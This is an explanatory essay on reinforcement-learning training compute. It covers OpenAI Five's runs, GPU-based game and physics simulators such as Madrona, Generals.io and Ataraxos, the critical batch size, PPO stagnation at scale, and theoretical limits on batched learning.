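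OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement since The International mainly to eight times as much training computation. The company had already given most of the project's computers to this one model, so it could not speed up training much by adding machines and trained for longer instead. The April version won 99.9% of its games against the version that had lost at The International. This win rate somewhat overstates the improvement, because the games used the latest rules and the older version had trained on earlier ones.

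The agent played about 45,000 years of Dota in total. At 250 years a day, that amounts to 180 days of training, spread over ten months. When Valve changed the game's rules, OpenAI used a process it called surgery to adapt the trained parameters to the new version instead of starting again.

The figure of 770 petaflop/s-days understates the project's total computation, and Berner and colleagues advise treating it "with a large grain of salt". It covers only the optimizer GPUs, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost, and leaves out the forward-pass GPUs, CPU cores, smaller experiments and false starts. It also depends on when OpenAI decided the run began, since earlier work had shaped the system.

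### Rerun

The ten-month run included some twenty major changes to the game, the network and its inputs, along with many experimental settings that OpenAI tried and dropped. To find out what the final system could do without this history, OpenAI trained a new agent from random parameters between May 18 and July 12, 2019, in a run called Rerun. It used the final version of the game and network throughout and followed a simpler training schedule.

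Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the main run's computation. After 42 days its TrueSkill rating was 258, compared with 254 for the version that had beaten OG. By the end it won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five and was still improving. OpenAI stopped there because it only wanted to check that its final code and settings could reproduce the result.

Repeated surgery had evidently left the original agent weaker than one trained from scratch could become. Restarting after every major change would still have been impractical, since twenty two-month runs would have taken 40 months. OpenAI also could not have begun with Rerun, because the final settings were developed during the longer run.

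The 150 petaflop/s-days used for Rerun is therefore an estimate of the compute needed to train such an agent once the method is known. The evidence for Rerun's strength is also narrower than for the main run, because its win rate comes from games against an agent trained in the same way and OpenAI lists no matches between Rerun and professional teams.

Agents trained from scratch also had trouble with Divine Rapier, a powerful weapon that a hero drops on dying, so that either side can pick it up. When they could buy it from the start of training, they sometimes got worse as they used it more. With the item banned, they kept improving. OpenAI suspected that the weapon made rewards too erratic for the network to predict. The problem had not shown up in the original long run, where the agent encountered the weapon only after months of training.

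With 32 updates per version and 983,040 steps per update, even Rerun, the shorter run, had learned from roughly 7,000 years of one team's play by day 42. A person who played eight hours a day for ten years would have a little over three years of play, about one two-thousandth as much.

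## How cheap has parallel game experience become since?

OpenAI Five's games ran on CPUs and its neural network on GPUs in other machines, so every action needed a round trip between machines. Since 2021, researchers have moved the game onto the same chip as the neural network. One strategy game now runs at 42.8 million turns a second on a single GPU. Two mostly academic teams have used such simulators to beat top human players, each with less than $10,000 worth of computing for the final agent.

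### A game written as arrays

A CPU core handles complicated, branching rules well, but a GPU is fast only when it applies one instruction to thousands of numbers. A programmer therefore has to make every copy of the game do the same arithmetic at the same time.

This starts with storing the state of all the copies together. In the online game Generals.io, for example, players move armies around a grid and try to capture each other's base. For 1,000 copies of the game on a 24-by-24 grid, one array holds 576,000 unit counts and another holds the owner of each square.

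The rules then become operations on whole arrays. When a units attack a square that holds d enemy units, the two sides cancel one for one:

units left = |a − d|, and the attacker takes the square if a > d.

A single subtraction instruction can resolve the battles in all 1,000 games. Most squares have no battle, but the GPU does the arithmetic for them anyway, and a mask (an array of zeros and ones) cancels the result. This wastes some work but is much faster than running separate code for each square. When a game ends, the simulator overwrites that game's part of the arrays with a new starting board from a pool prepared earlier.

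The simulator writes observations to GPU memory, and the neural network reads them and writes its moves there, so neither has to be copied between the CPU and the GPU. The Generals.io agent reads 38 numbers for each of the 576 squares. At four bytes per number, the observations of both players take up about 175 kilobytes per turn. At 42.8 million turns a second, that would be about 7.5 terabytes a second, far more than the connection between a CPU and a GPU can carry.

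### Isaac Gym, Brax and Madrona

Robotics adopted the approach early. According to *Isaac Gym* (2021), an earlier project had used almost 30,000 CPU cores to train a robot to solve a Rubik's Cube. Some simulators already ran the physics on a GPU but copied the results back to the CPU. Nvidia's Isaac Gym kept the physics, observations and rewards on the GPU throughout training. According to *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes its successor, Isaac Gym cut training times from days to hours.

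Google's Brax, from the same year, also runs simulation and learning on one chip. It is written in JAX, a programming library that compiles array operations for GPUs and TPUs. *A Review of Nine Physics Engines for Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) contrasts Brax with most of the other simulators reviewed, which run the simulation on a CPU and the learning on a GPU or TPU.

Brax's compiled program fixes the shape of the simulated body, so a batch can't mix robots with different limbs. *Kinetix* (2024), a physics environment written in JAX, avoids this by running the same calculation for every scene, whatever objects it contains.

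Games with a changing number of objects are harder to simulate in parallel. In OpenAI's 3D hide-and-seek game, agents move boxes and lock them in place. One copy of the game may hold more objects than another, and when an agent tries to lock a box, the simulator has to trace a line through the scene to find it. A program made of fixed-size arrays has to reserve enough space in every copy for the most crowded scene.

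*An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation* (Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) describes Madrona, an engine for building GPU simulators. All copies of the simulated world share one table for each type of object, with one row per object and a column that records which copy it belongs to. Adding an object adds a row, and removing one frees its space for any copy to use. The programmer writes a rule for a single object, and the GPU runs it on many rows in parallel.

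A version of hide-and-seek built on Madrona ran at over 1.9 million steps a second on one GPU. Across several environments, Madrona was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as existing open-source CPU simulators, but only 5 to 33 times as fast as well-optimised code on a 32-thread CPU, so much of the larger speedup came from the inefficiency of the older code. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *SRL*, kept the older approach of simulating on CPUs and used more than 15,000 cores to train agents for a harder version of hide-and-seek.

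*GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving simulator built on Madrona. A Stanford course lecture, *High-Throughput World Simulation for Agent Training* (2025), compares it with Waymax, a driving simulator written in JAX. Waymax wasted much of its memory on empty slots because the number of cars and pedestrians varies widely between recorded traffic scenes. It peaked at about 65,000 agent steps a second, against 2.3 million for GPUDrive.

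### Generals.io at 42.8 million turns a second

For *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) rewrote Generals.io in JAX and trained an agent on it from random parameters. In the two-player version, each player sees only the squares next to their own territory. A turn lasts half a second, and each player can move one army one square.

They timed the simulator with random moves. With 262,144 copies on one Nvidia H200 GPU, it ran at 42.8 million turns a second. That was about 4,900 times as fast as an older simulator, published by two of the same researchers in 2025, which reached 8,800 turns a second on a CPU machine with 64 threads.

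The GPU accounts for less than half of this gain on a logarithmic scale. On the same CPU machine, the new simulator reached 684,000 turns a second, 78 times the old figure. Moving it to the GPU multiplied the speed by another 63.

Running many copies on the GPU slowed each one down but raised total throughput. A single copy ran at 16,000 turns a second. With 262,144 copies, each ran at about 163 turns a second, or 80 times the speed of a live game, and total throughput was about 2,700 times that of a single copy. Quadrupling the number of copies from 65,536 to 262,144 raised throughput by only 12%, and double the larger number did not fit in the GPU's memory.

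At half a second per turn, 42.8 million turns are 21.4 million seconds of play. The simulator gets through that every second, so in a day it covers

21.4 million × 86,400 seconds ≈ 58,600 years of play.

OpenAI Five, with over 100,000 cores, averaged 250.

Rewriting a game could easily change its rules by accident. To check for this, Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ranked games from the live site in their simulator. The simulator's board matched the board in the game's own engine on every square after each of 3.9 million turns.

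### What the agent actually trained on

The figure of 58,600 years is for a simulator in which neither player is trying to play well. Training also requires the network to choose a move for both players on every turn and the optimizer to update the network from the results.

The final agent trained for seven days on four H200s. In each round of training, every GPU played 512 copies of the game for 512 turns and then updated the network. Together, the four GPUs produced about 1.05 million turns per round. The team deployed the network from round 38,000, which had trained on about 40 billion turns, or 630 years of play, at about 90 years a day.

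At full speed, the simulator could have produced all 40 billion turns on one GPU in about 16 minutes. The team showed what took up the rest of the week by training 20 smaller agents for 24 hours each and varying the share of the samples that the optimizer used.

| Share of samples used | Rounds in 24 hours | Seconds per round |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9,448 | 9.1 |
| 50% | 6,870 | 12.6 |
| 75% | 5,401 | 16.0 |
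| 100% | 4,437 | 19.5 |

Each additional quarter of the samples added about 3.4 seconds, so the optimizer also needed about 3.4 seconds for the first quarter. That leaves 5.7 seconds for playing the games and everything else. The simulator would need only about a tenth of a second of this per round, even at the 2.5 million turns a second it reached with just 256 copies. Choosing over half a million moves with the network probably took most of the remaining time.

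The first 100-fold of the 4,900-fold speedup accounts for nearly all the time saved. At 8,800 turns a second, the older simulator would have needed 52 days to produce 40 billion turns on its 64-thread machine. A simulator 100 times as fast would have needed about half a day, so the remaining 49-fold speedup could save at most another half-day.

Because samples were so quick to generate, the team could also train the final agent on only the quarter with the largest estimated advantage, positive or negative, and discard the rest. Many turns come from games that one side has virtually won, where the choice of move makes little difference. Among the smaller agents, those that discarded samples learned about as much per simulated turn as those that used them all, but they completed more rounds in 24 hours and finished 150 to 250 Elo points ahead on average.

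The agent also used less human knowledge. The team's previous agent had started by imitating expert players, received extra rewards for gaining land and units, and trained against a population of three models. The new agent started with random play and learned only from wins and losses, although its first games placed the two generals a few squares apart.

Extra rewards still helped in short runs. In a separate experiment with one GPU per agent, agents with extra rewards led those without by about 150 Elo points after 24 hours and about 90 after 48. Straka and colleagues suspect that the lead would keep shrinking with more training, but they did not run the comparison for as long as they trained the final agent.

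### First on the ladder

The agent played on the game's public ranking ladder from April 8 to June 8, 2026, running on a laptop without a GPU. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped this period and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. Against people rated 100 or higher, the strongest group, it won 69.6% of its games.

Straka and colleagues also tracked its games against the two highest-rated human players until September. It won 189 and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, and 32 and 18 against shimatetsu. It beat the team's previous agent 22–1, losing once because of a connection failure.

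The records against individual players are the strongest evidence for calling the agent superhuman. Its overall lead is less certain because it depends on the rating method. Straka and colleagues recomputed everyone's ratings from 173,776 ranked games, and the agent came first under all six methods. But under the method that gave the most weight to recent games, there was a 25% chance that some other player was rated at least as high. Generals.io has only several thousand active players, so reaching the top is a weaker test than beating the world champions at Dota 2.

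The final run used 672 GPU-hours. That would cost about $1,750 at the hourly price implied by the cost of Ataraxos, a Stratego program trained on slightly older GPUs. All the experiments in the paper used about 3,550 GPU-hours, not counting earlier development runs.

### Ataraxos and the cost of Stratego

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's identity stays hidden until it fights, and the pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways. Search like AlphaZero's doesn't work directly because the exact position is unknown.

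DeepMind spent heavily on Stratego. In 2022, its program DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on a website for the game, but most strong players had left the site by then. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, it won 19 and lost 9, and most of the top-ranked players it faced beat it.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) introduced a program called Ataraxos. Over three weeks, it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. Niemeijer earned an extra $100 for each win and knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could safely repeat any trick that worked. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship.

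Ataraxos trained by self-play on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs for one week. A second network was then trained on four GPUs for four days to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. During a match, the program uses these predictions to fill in the board, plays out each possible move many times and adjusts its choice according to the results.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos | DeepNash ÷ Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 GPUs for a week, then 4 for four days | |
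| Cost at 2025 prices | $3.0–4.5 million | under $8,000 | about 500 |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million | about 34 |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | about 50 billion | 100–200 |

Ataraxos's developers made the comparison. DeepNash's training cost is a rough estimate because the length of the training comes from one author's memory. The two programs never played each other because DeepMind said DeepNash's code no longer works.

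The cost fell about 500-fold and the number of games about 34-fold, so each game cost about 15 times less. More efficient learning reduced the number of games, which accounts for the larger part of the saving. Each game cost less because of the fast simulator, newer chips, and a learning step that used only about a quarter of the moves, so the simulator alone cut the direct cost by at most a factor of 15.

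### How Ataraxos learned from fewer games

Self-play tends to cycle between strategies when players have hidden information. If one side bluffs too often, the other learns to challenge every attack. Bluffing then stops working, so the first side gives it up, and the cycle continues. Ataraxos reduced these swings by penalizing the network for becoming too predictable. It started training with a strong penalty and large updates, then reduced both as the agent improved.

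Like the Generals.io agent, Ataraxos learned only from moves with a large estimated advantage. This made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast and, unexpectedly, improved learning per simulated move. Sokota and colleagues do not know why. In Generals.io, the same method saved time without clearly improving learning per turn, so the improvement in learning may depend on the game or on other training settings.

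The simulator mattered mainly because it made the project possible on university hardware. Sokota and colleagues wrote it in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language for GPUs, and aimed for about 10 million board updates a second. The network's input for one Stratego position contains 48,700 numbers, because it includes a detailed history of the pieces. Each GPU played 1,536 games for 202 moves between updates. At four bytes per number, storing every input would take about 60 gigabytes, most of an H100's memory. To save memory, the simulator stored a compact record of each game and rebuilt the inputs when the optimizer needed them.

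As with Generals.io, the simulator could run much faster than it did in training. The main run's 208 billion moves took a week on 16 GPUs, or about 21,500 moves a second on each GPU, which is about 1/500 of the speed the developers had aimed for.

Better learning made Ataraxos much more sample-efficient than DeepNash, but still far less so than a person. Its 163 million games are about 900 times as many as a person would play in fifty years at ten a day. Learning Go also came to require less computation, partly through better training methods such as those in David Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019).

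### What richer worlds cost

Generals.io and Stratego have few rules and small boards. Dota has far more rules, and each one would need rewriting to run on a GPU. Tools such as Madrona reduce that work, but they can't reduce the computation that a complicated world needs.

On an Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, *CRESSim-Neo* ran CartPole, a simple exercise in which a cart on a rail balances a pole, at 2.03 million steps a second. When the task was to push a soft object, throughput fell to 8,860 steps a second, about 230 times less. The simulator represents the object as many particles and has to correct their positions repeatedly to keep them the right distances apart. The CartPole figure came from running 8,192 copies in parallel, while throughput on the soft-object task stopped rising beyond about 512 copies.

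| World | What the simulator computes | Hardware | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generals.io, two players | arithmetic on a 24-by-24 grid | one H200 GPU | 42.8 million |
| Generals.io, four players | the same, with more armies and views | one H200 GPU | 18.6 million |
| CartPole | one sliding and one hinged joint | one RTX 4090 GPU | 2.03 million |
| Hide-and-seek | 3D collisions and lines of sight | one GPU | over 1.9 million |
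| Pushing a soft object | many linked particles | one RTX 4090 GPU | 8,860 |
| Generals.io, older simulator | arithmetic on a 24-by-24 grid | 64 CPU threads | 8,800 |

The hardware differs between rows, and a "step" covers a different amount of simulated time in each world, so only large differences in speed are meaningful. Even so, the soft-object simulation on a modern GPU is about as slow as the old Generals.io simulator was on a CPU. Simulating 40 billion steps of it for an agent would take 52 days on one such GPU.

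In worlds like this, a faster simulator would still shorten training. For most of CRESSim-Neo's heavier tasks, the full training loop ran almost as fast as the simulator alone, so the simulator took up nearly all the training time.

The size of the network and the number of characters it controls also affect how training time is split between simulation and the network. Stanford gives two examples that use Madrona. In an obstacle-course game with a small network, simulation took 62% of the training time, choosing actions 12.5% and updating the network 24%. In a video game with two teams of six, where the network controlled 12 characters at once, simulation took 22%. A faster simulator could cut training time by more than half in the first game but by less than a quarter in the second.

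Spare simulator speed has other uses. In a cooperative cooking game, Stanford's simulator reached 42 million steps a second with about 256,000 copies of the game, but the learning gains from adding copies levelled off far below that speed. The lecture suggests using the spare capacity to train against a wider range of partners, so that an agent can cooperate with strangers and not only with copies of itself. Researchers working on the obstacle course used their spare capacity to train many agents of different skill levels, to estimate how hard the course would be for people. They simulated 26 years of play in 13 hours.

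## Why does eight times the hardware not give eight times the speed?

The simulators built since 2021 can produce samples far faster than an optimizer can learn from them in small batches. The obvious use for the surplus is to put more samples into each update. Berner and colleagues at OpenAI tested how much time this saves by training scaled-down versions of OpenAI Five with different batch sizes and comparing how quickly they reached the same TrueSkill ratings. Raising the batch from 123,000 steps to 983,000, Rerun's batch size, took eight times as many optimizer GPUs, and eight times as many processor cores and forward-pass GPUs to supply them with new games. The larger system reached a rating of 175 about 2.5 times as fast.

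Eight times as many machines running for 1/2.5 of the time do 8 / 2.5 = 3.2 times the computation and use about 3.2 times as many samples to reach the same skill. Berner and colleagues estimated that Rerun would have taken about five months instead of two with the smaller batch.

The test covered only early training. The runs lasted about a week, and a rating of 175 is far below the 258 that Rerun reached after 42 days. The speed-up was larger at 175 than at 100, so it may have kept growing in longer runs. OpenAI also used the same learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, at every batch size, because tuning it for each one would have cost too much. Larger batches usually work best with higher learning rates, so a tuned run might have gained more.

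### Noise in the gradient

At each update, the optimizer computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction in which a small change improves the training objective fastest. The true gradient is an average over all the situations the policy might meet. The optimizer can only estimate it from the samples in the batch, and any one sample may be misleading, as when a hero wins a fight by luck after a poor decision.

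A gradient estimated from a small batch is mostly noise, so much of each update goes in useless directions. Larger batches reduce the noise, but once two separate batches give almost the same gradient, doubling the batch size doubles the work and barely changes the update.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, put a number on the turning point. They wrote G for the true gradient and Σ for the covariance of the gradients of single samples. The sum of the variances, tr(Σ), then measures the noise in one sample. If the samples are independent, averaging B of them divides the noise by B. The batch size at which noise and signal are equal is

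B* = tr(Σ) / |G|².

The gradient noise scale takes little compute to measure when many GPUs share the work, because the optimizer only has to compare the length of the gradient on one GPU with the length of the average gradient across all of them.

A noisy gradient calls for a shorter step, because the part of the step that is noise tends to make things worse. By their calculation, the best step is shorter than it would be with a perfect gradient by a factor of 1 + B*/B, and the improvement from the update shrinks by the same factor. A learner therefore needs more updates to reach a given skill:

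updates needed = S_min × (1 + B*/B),

where S_min is the number it would need with perfect gradients. Multiplying by B gives the number of samples:

samples needed = E_min × (1 + B/B*), with E_min = B* × S_min.

If the batch size B is much smaller than B*, doubling it almost halves the number of updates and barely increases the number of samples. If B is much larger than B*, doubling it almost doubles the number of samples and barely reduces the number of updates. At B = B*, the learner needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of samples. McCandlish and colleagues call B* the critical batch size.

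The derivation treats the objective as a smooth bowl around the current parameters and covers only one update, so the formulas needed testing on real training runs. McCandlish and colleagues trained networks on image, language and game tasks at many batch sizes, tuning the learning rate for each. Most results followed the predicted curve closely. The noise scale predicted the measured critical batch size to within about a factor of ten, across tasks where both varied by six orders of magnitude.

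### What the formula makes of the Dota test

The Dota result gives one equation for B*:

(1 + B*/122,880) / (1 + B*/983,040) = 2.5.

Its solution is B* ≈ 270,000. Even with an unlimited batch, the speed-up over the smaller system could then never exceed 1 + 270,000/122,880, or about 3.2. (It is a coincidence that the extra computation is also 3.2.)

| Hardware and batch, relative to 123,000 steps | Speed-up | Computation for the same skill |
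|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2× | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 4× | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 8× (measured) | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 16× | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 32× | 3.0 | 11 |
| unlimited | 3.2 | unlimited |

The speed-up from eight times the hardware is the only measurement here. The curve has one unknown, so fitting it to that measurement makes it pass through the point. The fit therefore illustrates the formula but does not test it.

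Computer engineers will recognise the pattern as Amdahl's law. If a share p of a program's running time can be divided among n machines and the rest cannot, the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

Setting p to 0.69 and n to 8 in Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 2.5, and the limit for large n is again 3.2. The two formulas are algebraically the same. The 31% that can't be split across machines is the time for S_min updates, which must run one after another even when every gradient is perfect. The extra machines mostly sit idle in Amdahl's program, but here they keep producing samples that hardly change the update.

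The more important difference is that B* changes during training, whereas an ordinary program has a fixed p. McCandlish and colleagues worked with OpenAI's Dota team to measure the noise scale in an early version of the five-player agent. The noise scale was about 100,000 at the start and averaged 24 million over the run. With these values, the formula predicts that eight times the hardware gives a speed-up of 1.6 at the start and 7.7 over the whole run. OpenAI's figure of 2.5, from early in training, falls between them.

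The two papers may count samples differently, because each time step in Dota yields an observation for each of five heroes. If McCandlish and colleagues counted heroes separately, the predictions become 1.1 and 6.8, and the measured figure still falls between them. McCandlish and colleagues did not have the resources for the full set of runs on five-player Dota, so they had no measured critical batch size to compare with the noise scale.

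The range for a full-length run is therefore very wide. If B* stayed at 270,000, perfect gradients would have saved Rerun only about a fifth of its updates. If B* averaged 24 million, Rerun made about 25 times as many updates as it needed, and a much larger system could have finished the run in days. Berner and colleagues call their results "inconclusive" for most of training.

### Why harder tasks can use more hardware

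McCandlish and colleagues expected B* to be larger for harder tasks. Samples from a complicated game differ more from one another, so their gradients vary more. Rewards that arrive rarely, or long after the decision that earned them, add to the noise. B* should also rise during training, because the policy learns the easy things first. As it nears its best performance, the gradient shrinks while the noise stays about the same.

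Their measurements of the critical batch size fit both expectations:

| Task | Early in training | Average over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 20 | 200 |
| Recognising objects in photographs | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| Predicting text (in tokens) | 700 | 100,000 |
| Seven Atari games (in frames) | 100–1,000 | 400–8,000 |
| Dota, one against one | 50,000 | 3 million |
| Dota, five against five | not measured | over 8 million (estimate) |

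The size of the network by itself made little difference to the noise scale. In the language experiments, larger and smaller networks had about the same noise scale when they performed equally well.

Dota's noise scale was roughly a thousand times that of Atari, yet a Dota agent needed far fewer than a thousand times as many updates. McCandlish and colleagues suggest that perhaps much of the extra computation for more powerful models will be parallelizable. If they are right, the tasks that need the most experience can also use the most of it in parallel. Easy games can use far fewer parallel copies. The Atari agents played five steps per copy between updates, so even a critical batch size of 8,000 frames corresponds to only 1,600 copies.

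Since B* rises during training, a developer could start with small batches and enlarge them later. Under the same theory, the best batch size at each point is proportional to the square root of the noise scale. McCandlish and colleagues calculated that this schedule would save only about 4% when training a model to read house numbers from photographs, although their test run saved somewhat more. The saving should be larger where the noise scale changes as much as it did in Dota.

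### Old samples and reused samples

The formulas assume that the samples come from the current policy, but in a system as distributed as OpenAI Five, they often come from a slightly older version.

To measure the effect of stale samples, Berner and colleagues made the workers hold their samples in a queue before sending them. Samples about eight versions old slowed training markedly, although the delay was only a few minutes in a run of months. An old sample shows which actions worked for an earlier policy, in situations that the current one may handle differently. If the policy has already made a good action much more likely, PPO's 20% clip also removes the effect of old samples of that action.

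OpenAI therefore aimed for a staleness between zero and one. Rerun published a new version of the parameters about every 67 seconds, and producing finished samples with a new version took one to two minutes. A faster optimizer makes the data staler unless the simulator speeds up as well. If faster chips had cut the interval between versions to 8 seconds without speeding up the games, roughly 7 to 14 versions would have been published in the time it took to produce the samples.

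In one comparison, OpenAI removed the staleness altogether by letting the optimizer use only samples from the latest version of the network, each at most once. This synchronous system improved about as much per update as the normal one but took nearly three times as long to reach a rating of 150, because machines stood idle while waiting. Agents that simulate on the same GPU as the network, such as the Generals.io agent, avoid the problem because they can alternate between playing and learning with little idle time.

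OpenAI also tested whether it could simulate less gameplay by having the optimizer learn from each sample several times. The team kept the optimizer the same and cut the number of rollout workers to a half, a quarter and an eighth. Using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning. With an eighth of the workers, the optimizer used each sample about six times, and the agent's rating levelled off below 75, well below that of OpenAI's hand-written bot.

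Doubling the number of workers helped slightly, even though the optimizer then had more samples than it could use. If the optimizer draws as many samples as arrive, uniformly at random and with replacement, about 37% of them are never used and about 26% are used more than once. Repeats are less common when there are more samples to draw from.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reuse, because fewer workers also meant fewer games in progress and so less varied samples, but Berner and colleagues took the result as a sign of "how sample inefficient" their methods are. Their agent could not take more than a couple of useful steps from the same experience, so it needed a constant supply of new games. Rollout workers run on processor cores, which are easier and cheaper to add than GPUs, so adding workers is an inexpensive way to speed up training when an optimizer is reusing samples.

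### Why PPO stops improving

Many agents trained with PPO stop improving well short of the best possible score, so a fast simulator cannot help them just by letting them play for longer. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) traces one cause of this stagnation to the same balance of noise and step length.

PPO usually works in rounds. It plays with a fixed policy to collect a set of samples, then goes over that set several times in small pieces called minibatches, updating the network after each one. It then discards the samples and plays again with the new policy. Beukman and colleagues treat each whole round as one long step of the policy. The step's length is how much the policy changes between rounds, and its noise is how poorly the collected games represent the policy's true average result.

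If the steps are too long for the amount of noise, the policy keeps jumping around a good solution without settling on it. By McCandlish and colleagues' formula, the best step length is proportional to 1 / (1 + B*/B), so it shrinks as B* grows. A step length that suits the start of training therefore eventually becomes too long unless the batch grows too.

Beukman and colleagues tested this on 512 simulated two-dimensional robots, each of which had to move to a target. They controlled the step size by varying the strength of PPO's pull towards an older version of the policy. A stronger pull makes each round's change smaller. With a weak pull, the agents' scores levelled off early, while the updates to their networks stayed large. Agents stuck at a dead end should show small updates, so the scores were flat because the networks kept changing without improving.

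To rule out other explanations, they changed the pull partway through training. Agents that had stopped improving began learning again as soon as the pull was strengthened, and ended up as good as agents trained with the strong pull throughout. When the pull was weakened, good agents fell back to the lower score. So the networks could still learn, and the samples still contained something to learn from. Tuning the learning rate of the small updates inside each round could not make up for rounds that moved the policy too far.

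If the pull is too strong, the agent learns too slowly to reach its best score before the samples run out. The right balance depends on the length of the run. In a longer run, the agent should collect more samples for each unit of change in its policy.

Making more passes over the same samples also lengthens the step, so when the pull was weak, extra passes made the agents level off sooner. But these experiments used eight passes as the standard setting, while even two or three hurt OpenAI Five. The amount of reuse that works evidently depends on the rest of the setup.

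### A million copies and a trillion steps

Adding parallel environments increases the number of samples collected in each round, which reduces the noise. It also keeps the policy fixed for more samples before PPO replaces it, which strengthens the pull toward that policy and makes the step smaller relative to the amount of play. In the robot experiments, agents that collected more samples per round kept improving at settings where agents that collected fewer levelled off.

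Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit on a much smaller scale in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*. They trained agents to navigate mazes using 64 or 256 parallel copies of the simulation, with the same total number of steps. The agents trained with 256 copies made fewer, larger updates and generally scored better.

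Running more copies of the simulation produces more samples per round to divide into minibatches. Beukman and colleagues recommend keeping the minibatch size and learning rate unchanged and making more updates per round. They tried this on robot-hand tasks in Isaac Gym, where earlier researchers had used 24,576 copies and minibatches of 98,304 samples. Reducing the minibatch size to the standard 16,384, with no other change, made PPO perform much better and narrowed its gap to a newer method.

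The largest test used Kinetix, a 2D physics environment written in JAX that generates an endless variety of small tasks. With the usual 2,048 copies of the environment, the agents levelled off after less than ten billion steps and then got worse. When Beukman and colleagues ran 1,048,576 copies across 128 GPUs, the agents kept improving up to a trillion steps and reached much higher scores. The gain was largest on the hardest set of tasks, while about 65,000 copies seemed to be enough for the easiest.

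The rounds ran one after another. About a million copies each played 256 steps per round, so a round contained 268 million samples and a trillion steps took about 3,700 rounds. With 2,048 copies, the same amount of play would have taken 1.9 million rounds.

But each of the 3,700 rounds included 8,192 sequential updates, or about 30 million in all. The usual setup would have needed about 490 million, so 512 times as many copies cut the number of sequential updates by a factor of only 16. All of that reduction came from larger minibatches, which the team used as a compromise. The recommended recipe keeps minibatches the same size, which would not have reduced the number of updates at all. With smaller minibatches, the agent learned slightly more from each sample, but the GPUs were partly idle and training took much longer. The agent performed significantly worse with the usual 32 minibatches,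 each made 512 times as large.

Much of the evidence suggests that the improvement came from the number of samples per round. The million-copy run also searched through more tasks to find useful ones, but doing this with 8,192 copies did not stop the agents from levelling off. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth with 8,192 copies did avoid an early plateau, but that run was too slow to reach the same amount of play. A builder with few machines could get the same effect as a million copies by storing the samples from many short runs before each round of learning, though this would take longer and need more storage.

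The results come from three runs per setting, and the smaller systems ran for fewer steps because they were slower. The main limitation is that Beukman and colleagues studied only dense rewards, where the agent gets frequent feedback and a small improvement in behaviour earns a slightly higher score. When the agent must first find a rare reward by chance, there may be no gradient to measure more accurately. They leave such tasks to future work.

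### How many rounds does a learner need?

The experiments can't show whether a better algorithm could learn everything in a few very large rounds. Theorists have studied this question in simpler settings, where they can prove how many rounds any algorithm needs, no matter how many samples each round contains.

The simplest setting is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. A learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs, and its regret is the total payoff it loses compared with always choosing the best one. In the batched version, it must plan each batch of choices in advance and sees the results only when the batch is finished. With two options and T choices, the smallest regret any learner can guarantee grows like √T. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) proves that about log₂ log T batches, or four for a trillion choices, are enough to achieve this rate.

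So few batches are enough because each can be much longer than the one before. After t choices, the learner may still be unable to detect a payoff difference of about 1/√t, so it can lose at most about t′/√t in a next batch that ends after t′ choices. If T is the total number of choices, this loss stays near √T as long as t′ is no larger than about √(T × t). With a trillion choices, the first batch ends after a million, the second after a billion and the third after about 32 billion. The fourth covers the rest, with a loss of a few times √T.

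The number of batches needed also grows as log log T in more complicated bandit problems. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) proves this for choices along a continuous range, and finds that letting the learner decide as it goes when to end each batch doesn't help much. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) finds that a learner that doesn't know in advance how clearly the best option stands out needs about log log T batches, and no more, to do nearly as well as one that does.

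A game is harder, because an action decides which situations the learner sees next. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers games with S states, A actions and H steps, which the learner plays K times. It proves that an algorithm needs at least on the order of H / log_A K batches, and also at least on the order of log₂ log₂ K, to keep its regret within √K times some polynomial in S, A and H.

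The first bound comes from a game that is like a series of combination locks. At each step, one action lets the learner continue and every other action leaves it stuck for the rest of the game. Suppose there are ten actions, the game lasts 1,000 steps and the learner plays it a billion times. The proof divides the game into stretches of 20 steps. A policy chosen in advance has about one chance in 10²⁰ of getting through an unknown stretch, so a billion attempts will almost certainly fail. The learner can use what it finds in one batch to get further in the next, but it advances by at most about one stretch per batch, so it needs roughly 50 batches.

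In this game, playing a trillion games in parallel instead of a billion lengthens the stretches to 26 steps but reduces the number of batches by only about a quarter, to about 38.

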